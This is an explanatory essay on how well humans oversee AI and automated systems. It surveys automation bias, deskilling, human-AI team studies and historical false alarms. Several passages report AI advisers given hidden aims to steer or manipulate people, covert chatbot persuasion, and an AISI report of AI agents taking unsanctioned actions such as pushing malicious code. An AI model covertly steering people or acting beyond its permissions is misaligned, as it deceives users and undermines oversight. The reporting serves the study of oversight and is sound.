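The trial's findings probably apply more to junior doctors than to experienced ones. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, and fewer than a quarter were experienced physicians, although experience made no difference to the results. A real system would also be unlikely to fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A slower decline would be harder to notice, but doctors could check the system's output against other information about the patient.

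*From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study in which advice from a systematically biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this loss.

### Experts who checked more and finished less

AI agents now do work that would take a person hours or days to check thoroughly. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an agent to analyze data. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, and they thought aloud as they worked.

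The data did not record which employees had left, as the instructions pointed out, so the agent had to invent a substitute. Without guidance, it built the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. For instance, if an agent assumes that employees who work late are about to leave, and then uses late work to predict departures, its model will look extremely accurate without having learned anything about who leaves. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

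The eight participants with the most data analysis experience broke the problem into parts, questioned assumptions and criticised the agent's work more often than the 12 novices did. They averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for the novices. Two experts realised that their model was circular, but no novice did. However, only two of the eight experts finished a working analysis with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. Two designers handed in complete analyses but could not answer any of the questions about them.

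Experts didn't always check the work closely. Three of the eight scored zero on understanding, including one who handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before looking at the result. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their finished work, but it was no better than anyone else's. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated.

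Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses, since a sample of 20 people from one company is too small and narrow to establish much. The time limit also contributed to the conflict between checking and finishing. Job applicants had several days to do the same exercise without AI, and in that time an expert might have both understood the work and completed it. But many workplaces impose such limits, and a manager who counts finished analyses would have preferred the two designers to the experts who found the flaw.

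### Losing the skill to check

A person who relies on a machine for long enough may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test of this among doctors who use software that marks possible bowel growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The 2025 study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they performed without it.

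The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so different patients or a seasonal change might explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

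| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate, but the trial couldn't rule out a substantial loss. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients at the time, while the Norwegians had stopped. Both results could be right if the effect fades once doctors work without help again.

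An overseer who lost skill would catch fewer errors even if she weighed the machine's advice without bias. A doctor might examine the parts of the screen that the software left unmarked as carefully as ever but no longer recognise a flat growth. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors moved their eyes less while using such software, which might explain how the skill fades.

### Do people and AI do better together?

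Individual experiments don't settle whether adding a person usually helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second comparison is demanding and slightly unfair to the combination, because the better of two measured scores is usually inflated a little by chance.

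The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
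|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when to trust the machine. People who could barely spot fake reviews themselves could not tell which of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Doctors who supervise the hypothetical DocBot may therefore struggle to catch its errors, because it is right more often than they are.

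The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. Tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but it wasn't statistically significant. Oversight mostly involves choosing between options, because the reviewer has to accept or reject the machine's output.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. That might suggest the problem was disappearing, but a larger update makes this less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, people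 with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the agents' errors may remain, but the pattern matches the one the researchers had found by hand.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI rather than alone. This doesn't contradict the losses for people and AI together, which are measured against whichever did better alone. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. In a second dataset, where the AI gave advice and people couldn't question it, they didn't improve on the cases where the AI was wrong.

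### Could the experiments be unfair to people?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments make people look worse than they are. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, so participants had little chance to find out when the AI tended to be wrong.

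In the studies without this feedback, people and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.17 standard deviations. In those with feedback they did better by 0.12, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its advice. There, the combination did better by 0.30 with feedback and worse by 0.31 without it. An explanation can make bad advice sound convincing, and people may need to see some explanations turn out to be wrong before they can tell good ones from bad.

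None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so some other difference between the studies might explain the results. Feedback is also scarce in many real oversight jobs. A radiologist who approves a scan may not learn for years, if ever, that it showed a tumour, so the experiments without feedback may be more realistic models of her work.

Berger and colleagues cite a stronger objection by Jessica Hullman and colleagues, who argue that many experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right answer. If a system is usually right and participants have no information that distinguishes its errors, their best policy is to follow it every time. Accepting wrong advice in that situation doesn't meet the definition of automation bias, because no available information showed that the advice was wrong, but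 an experimenter who knows the answers may still call it bias.

### Sensible reliance and evolved bias

Checking may not be worth the time, even when it would reveal an error. Suppose that 1% of a system's outputs are wrong and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking 1,000 outputs takes 50 hours and finds at most ten errors, or one for every five hours of work. That is clearly worthwhile if the errors are fatal doses. It probably isn't if they are misspelt names, so a reviewer who skims the names isn't showing bias.

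But light checking that is sensible for the reviewer may not be sensible for everyone else, because skimming prescriptions saves her time while patients bear the risk. Light checking also depends on the system staying as good as it was when she decided to trust it, and if she rarely checks, she will be slow to notice that it has changed. How much to check is therefore partly up to the hospital, which can compare error rates across thousands of cases. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

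Workload explains much of the older evidence. The students in Parasuraman's experiment did well when they had only the engines to watch, and Mackworth's observers missed signals even though they had no automation to rely on. We don't need a special tendency to trust machines to explain either result. In the heart-sound trial, the lack of feedback probably made the decline harder to see.

These explanations don't fit the Greek teachers, who had one short exercise to mark, no other task, and a list telling them which answers were right. The AI label still made a difference. The experiment is some of the best evidence that people sometimes defer to a machine because it is a machine. It also suggests that this deference can be small, since the effect was 0.30 marks out of ten and appeared only when the mark was too harsh.

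It's unclear what role, if any, evolution plays here. Human ancestors had no machines to trust, so an evolutionary explanation would depend on people treating a machine as they would a knowledgeable person. The teachers' reluctance to depart from a colleague's mark fits that idea, but it also fits anchoring, a general tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees.

The critics' three main biases are also hard to find in these experiments. The teachers and doctors gained nothing if the AI was right, so they had no obvious motive to believe it, and the AI did not belong to their group. An overseer who chose the system or works for the company that sells it does have such a motive. The experiments on auditors and bargainers suggest that such an overseer would be more forgiving of the system's errors, but the experiments on teachers and doctors can't show by how much.

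## Do people know when a machine has shaped their judgement?

The teachers and doctors in these experiments checked answers that were either right or wrong. But people also give AI systems work that involves choosing between two reasonable options, such as two statistical methods, and a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will approve either. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a research post from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, tests what it describes as the usual assumption, that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. It also tests whether you can tell from the experts' own accounts when they haven't made those decisions.

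### A coin flip at a farming cooperative

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts data on a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions this involved:

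| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | By how much each changed over time | By their levels, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those that had enrolled | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |
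| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent's views.

On the first four decisions, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so analysts would have chosen it about 50% of the time if the agent had had no influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report the result as an effect of 72 percentage points, the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it (about 86%) and when it didn't (14%). If nobody picked an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flip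 determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and agreed with the agent about half the time by chance.

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Few decisions involved such a disagreement, though. In 77% of all decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers think many analysts had no opinion yet.

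The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect of 17 points (p = 0.069), which is compatible with no effect or with one about twice as large. The earlier choices had probably largely determined the recommendation by then. Each could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers used only the first four coin flips to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or ending the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The 82% is a rough figure because there were at most 50 recommendations to predict.

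### Persuaded, or just going along?

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

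Confabulation requires a false account, so leaving an AI agent out of an explanation isn't necessarily confabulation. Suppose an analyst follows an agent's suggestion to measure yield per hectare, and later says she chose that measure because farms record their costs in different ways. If the agent gave her that reason and it convinced her, her answer is true. She doesn't need to mention the agent, just as a doctor doesn't need to mention the textbook that taught her about a drug. But if she accepted the suggestion to save time, and adopted the agent's argument only when asked to justify the choice, she is rationalising.

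Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that they can't tell which happened. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which suggests that many were just going along. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes another reason people might not push back. Tomaino and his colleagues had people debate matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The partner was always an AI, but those who thought it was a person argued back more and were persuaded less. People tended to think an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

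Researchers could separate the explanations by having the agent recommend an option without giving reasons. If analysts still followed its recommendation 86% of the time, its arguments probably weren't the reason.

Even if the agent's arguments convinced the analysts, something was wrong with how they did it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The agent gave honest reasons, but it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. An analyst could also reasonably have assumed that the agent preferred one option because it had compared both and found that one better. She had no way of knowing that the coin flip had decided the preference, which made it worthless as evidence.

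Unlike people in the choice-blindness experiments, who explained choices they hadn't made, the analysts in the trial explained their own choices, so the reasons they gave could have been the real ones. The main objection to those experiments, that people may have noticed the swapped photograph and kept quiet, doesn't apply to the trial because nothing was swapped. The trial is more like the experiment with identical stockings, where researchers also detected an influence across a group that people rarely mentioned. But an argument about farm records might be a good reason to prefer one measure, while a stocking's place on a table is no reason to prefer it. Also, about one in six of the choices that matched the agent's (14 of every 86) would have been the same without it, though nobody can say which.

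Estate agents are a clearer example of professionals wrongly explaining their own judgements. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave them listings with altered asking prices. The altered prices influenced their valuations as much as students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Expertise may make such influences harder to see, because experts can easily find a respectable reason for their conclusions.

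### How far the trial can be trusted

Both options were defensible, so an analyst with an hour to finish could sensibly accept the agent's suggestion. Using the agent may even have improved the analysts' work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But only 11 people worked without AI, and as 新智元 notes, they had chosen to, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how they liked to work.

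The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which gives less protection against fitting the plan to the results. That matters more for the borderline 17-point result than for the 72-point one, which is too large for small changes in the analysis to explain. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but not farming. IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the effect, but with only 50 people the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

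In Ma and colleagues' smaller study, experts scrutinised an agent's output more often than novices did. The two results don't conflict, because an expert could find the circular model in that study by checking the work, while both options in the cooperative's data would have passed the check.

An agent without secret instructions might be more even-handed. However, when the researchers ran the agent with no assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Ordinary users may therefore get a consistent push in one direction, and it will be the same push for everyone using that agent. Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly between two options. If two of them use agents with the same preference and each follows it 86% of the time, they will agree on

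0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76%

of decisions, rather than 50%. A board that hired both for independent opinions might take their agreement as confirmation, when much of it came from the agent.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

The coding agent had no reason to harm the cooperative. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested AI advisers that worked against the people they were advising. PNAS published the final version in September 2026. Each of 233 participants rated the options in three imaginary decisions, talked to an adviser, and rated the options again. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one best option and three worse ones, such as a product that didn't exist.

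Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) compares three AI advisers. One was neutral. The second had a hidden instruction to earn points, with 100 for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best. The third had the same aim and a set of psychological tactics, including guilt and false urgency. The advisers with a hidden aim made people more likely to prefer a worse option, by up to 38 percentage points in the product decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the tactics didn't reliably increase the effect.

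In the product decisions, 98% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 87% for the adviser with only a hidden aim and 79% for the one that also used tactics. These ratings don't prove that people were fooled, since someone can find an adviser helpful and still suspect its motives. Without being asked, 13% of those whose adviser had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29% of those whose adviser also used tactics. Nobody with the neutral adviser did. More people may have noticed such signs without mentioning them.

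The tactics may therefore have made the adviser easier to spot without making it more effective. But each group had only about 40 people, so the difference between 13% and 29% is about six people. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might have examined a product more carefully if they were about to pay for it.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Hidden influence is not always this strong. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a company could change its users' politics by slanting its chatbot. The study involved 3,160 registered voters in three American states. They first used the researchers' own chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government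 to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was not statistically significant. The covert effect was barely significant on a scale combining three questions. The one open conversation moved support for the payment by 21 points.

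The main difficulty was getting basic income to come up. After five weeks, only a third of those with the covert chatbot had had a conversation that mentioned it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for all participants. Even then, 40% of the covert group never had such a conversation. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it averages about 0.057 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.60), still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. But these people averaged only about three to five such conversations each, and the chatbot had instructions to mention basic income only in passing.

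Before the main experiment, the researchers had also given some participants a chatbot with a hidden slant in favour of social media and paid them to discuss that subject with it. The effect was about five times as large as that of the covert remarks about basic income:

| What the chatbot did | How the subject came up | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly about basic income for eight weeks | Only if conversation led there | 0.034 |
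| Slanted a discussion of social media | Researchers paid people to discuss it | 0.168 |
| Argued openly about basic income once | Researchers set the topic | 0.36 |

The topics differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, so the 21 points might fade. The shift from the discussions of social media had fallen from 0.168 to 0.101 three weeks later.

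The chatbot evidently persuaded people even though it was open about its purpose. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, largely because they could produce more information faster. Coached human experts could match an AI only when it had to write at human speed and length. A person can know that an AI is trying to change her mind and still be unable to check everything it tells her.

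The small covert effect is reassuring about political persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments hasn't carried over to the real world. The small effect is less reassuring about oversight, because an overseer who reviews an AI's recommendations sees the AI's view in every case, often before forming her own, while a voter may use a chatbot for weeks without discussing basic income. In that respect the overseer is more like the analysts. The comparison also suggests that people most easily overlook influence when it comes as ordinary help with a task, there is no right answer to expose it, and they had no earlier opinion to compare with their new one.

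### What an overseer's account can prove

Suppose a hospital asks its radiologist to write a justification each time she approves an AI's recommendation in a borderline case. The hospital can check whether her reasons are sound and, if the analysts are a guide, largely trust her memory of what she decided. But it may also want to know whether she would have decided differently if the AI had recommended the opposite. However honest she is, she can only guess, because she never saw that version of the case.

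A good justification therefore says little about whether a review was independent. Imagine that half of a hospital's reviewers judge cases for themselves and half follow the AI. If 90% of the independent reviewers write a convincing justification, and so do 85% of the followers, who can borrow the AI's arguments, the chance that a convincing one came from an independent reviewer is

(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 51%

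The hospital has learned almost nothing about whether its reviewers judge independently, since it already knew the chance was 50%. Asking them whether they find the AI helpful wouldn't answer the question either, because most of Sabour and colleagues' participants said they found advisers helpful that were steering them towards bad options.

A record of the session would be better evidence than her recollection, because it would show whether she had stated a view before seeing the AI's and whether she had asked about alternatives. It still couldn't show what she would have done without the AI. Randomly varying the recommendation, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did, can show how much reviewers as a group depend on it, but not whether a particular radiologist judged a particular scan for herself.

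This matters less when a later test can show whether she was right, because the hospital can then judge her decisions by their results. It matters most in cases with no right answer, where the hospital is paying for her judgement and has little evidence beyond her own account that her decisions reflect it.

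## How have human overseers of dangerous technology performed?

After an accident, investigators often have more evidence than the overseer's own account, because warships and control rooms record much of what their instruments displayed. Case histories can therefore show how oversight works under real danger, but not how often it succeeds, because people investigate disasters thoroughly and often forget the ones that were averted.

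*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, notes that before June 1980 NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, kept no records of equipment faults that produced false warnings. Its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. Soviet incidents are more poorly documented. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes documents about accidents as virtually nonexistent, so historians depend on memoirs and interviews.

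The record on nuclear weapons is also hard to interpret because a nuclear war might leave nobody to study it. Suppose that each of ten false alarms would have started a war with no survivors if the officers on duty had believed it. Officers who recognize 99% of such alarms as false would avoid war through all ten about 90% of the time, while officers who recognize 80% would do so only about 11% of the time. In either case, anyone alive to study the record would find ten alarms and no war. Philosophers disagree about how far our survival counts as evidence that the officers were good at recognizing false alarms.

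### Knowing how it ended

Investigators also know what happened, which makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on this hindsight bias. Students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as true. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

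| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Across all the passages Fischhoff used, hearing an outcome raised its estimated likelihood by 10.8 percentage points on average. Some increase could be sensible, since a Gurkha victory is evidence that the Gurkhas were strong. So Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high.

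Hearing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who heard that the British had won gave more weight to the caution British officers had learned after early defeats. An investigator who knows that a ship shot down an airliner may likewise find the signs of an airliner more obvious than they could have been to the crew.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of hindsight bias and two failures. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found a smaller average effect of about 0.4. Hindsight bias is therefore probably real, and it can lead people to give overseers too much credit for guessing right as easily as too much blame for guessing wrong.

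### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors.

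Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. According to Podvig, he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and knew the new satellite system was unreliable. His crew also checked the satellite's picture and couldn't see the launches. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov said radar operators had told him they saw no missiles. He also said the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly that he became suspicious.

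Stanislav Petrov told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50, but he had reason to be more confident that the alarm was false. Suppose there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of an American attack that night and a 1 in 100 chance that the satellites would raise a false alarm. Even before considering the number of missiles reported, an alarm would be false about 99% of the time. Soviet leaders may have thought an attack was more likely than this. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, the KGB's chairman described the agency's main objective as not missing the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike.

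Petrov gave these reasons years later, so he may have worked some of them out afterwards. Chatham House, a British think tank, puts more weight on his gut feeling, which was guided by his experience of unreliable warning systems. But whatever first made him doubt the alarm, the satellite picture showed no launches that night, which was evidence that the alarm was false.

It is unclear whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. According to the BBC article, Soviet protocol was to retaliate, and Petrov decided not to report the apparent launches. Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where officers at several levels could have recognised it as false. Soviet plans also called for waiting to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Before that, leaders could at most have issued a preliminary command,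 which makes it possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig knows the procedures well, but nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed them if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

Petrov believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on as real. An incident from the mid-1970s gives some reason to doubt this. Podvig reports that a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the mistake. This is one of the few cases where historians can count how many overseers judged correctly, although an order to go on alert is much less serious than a warning of a missile attack.

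### What the sensors showed

American officers had more help from cross-checks. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reports that software for testing the computers had simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. This corrects the usual explanation, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff couldn't reproduce the exact failure.

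Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates gave an account of that night that he attributed to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser. An aide telephoned Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back, and he was a minute away from calling the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski may have been as good a judge as the NORAD officers, but only they could check the warning against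 sensors.

In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip caused another alarm by randomly replacing zeros with twos in messages that gave the number of incoming missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts saw different attacks. But bomber crews had already started their engines, because the duty officer had instructions to alert them at any sign of attack. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

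The senators concluded that the people in the system had prevented any irrevocable reaction to the false alarms. But officials had made the alarms more likely by refusing to pay for a separate test computer that NORAD had requested. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, GAO auditors blamed poor management and unsuitable computers. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome might have been much worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

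None of this shows how well the officers would have recognised a real attack. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, and none of the threats was an attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have had a perfect record. We therefore have some evidence about these overseers' catch rate, but none about their false override rate, the share of real attacks they would have dismissed. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry when they asked whether officers who were busy tracing false data could have coped if a real attack had followed.

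### The submarine B-59

The evidence is weaker for the most dramatic refusal. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, said decades later that the captain had ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. By Orlov's account, the captain calmed down after talking to the political officer and to Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them.

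Popular retellings turn this into a vote that Arkhipov alone blocked. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain gave the order at all. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov himself said the danger came later, when the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft fired near it. He said a captain could easily have dived and assumed that war had begun. If Orlov is right, extreme heat, bad air and lost contact with Moscow explain the captain's state of mind at least as well as any cognitive bias does.

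*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents during testing. The most serious failed because the human maintainer of a software project refused to approve malicious code. AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### The climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's recordings show the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

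The US Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's radar and computers had worked properly. They concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role in the incident. After an operator reported a brief military signal that probably came from another aircraft on the ground, one crew member seems to have made later readings fit the attack he expected. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment".

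The Vincennes's crew had reason to expect an attack. They were in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and intelligence reports had warned of F-14s at the airfield the airliner had just left. A year earlier, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose crew had not fired in defence. Only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. One sailor looked for the flight in a timetable but missed it.

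The displays made the mistake easier because the large screens didn't show altitude. The crew had to read it as a number on a small display and work out whether it was rising. Later analysts also noticed that the fleet's computers had reassigned the airliner's first track number to a distant American warplane that really was descending. Someone who asked about the old number may have received the warplane's data instead of the airliner's.

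David Carlson, the captain of a nearby frigate, wrote a year later that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. His crew weren't in the gun battle. He also knew by then what the aircraft was, so he may have remembered being more certain than he had been.

Petrov and the Vincennes crew both relied heavily on what they expected. Petrov doubted an unreliable machine because of his expectations, and he had other evidence to support his doubt. The Vincennes crew misreported the readings of a reliable machine because of theirs, even though they could have found the error by checking data already on the ship. Either piece of advice, to trust one's instincts or to trust the instruments, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

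### One minute to decide

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot.

A British military inquiry found that the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars, partly because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The jet's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so its crew couldn't draw on the wider network's picture of the sky. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

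This crew had little other information that could have shown the computer to be wrong, so automation bias explains the case less well than it first appears. The people who deployed an isolated battery where many friendly aircraft were flying arguably had a better chance to prevent the accident.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005, noting that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. In this war, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots faced only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles in addition to the nine real ones. A crew that accepted every report would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

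### Damage that became normal

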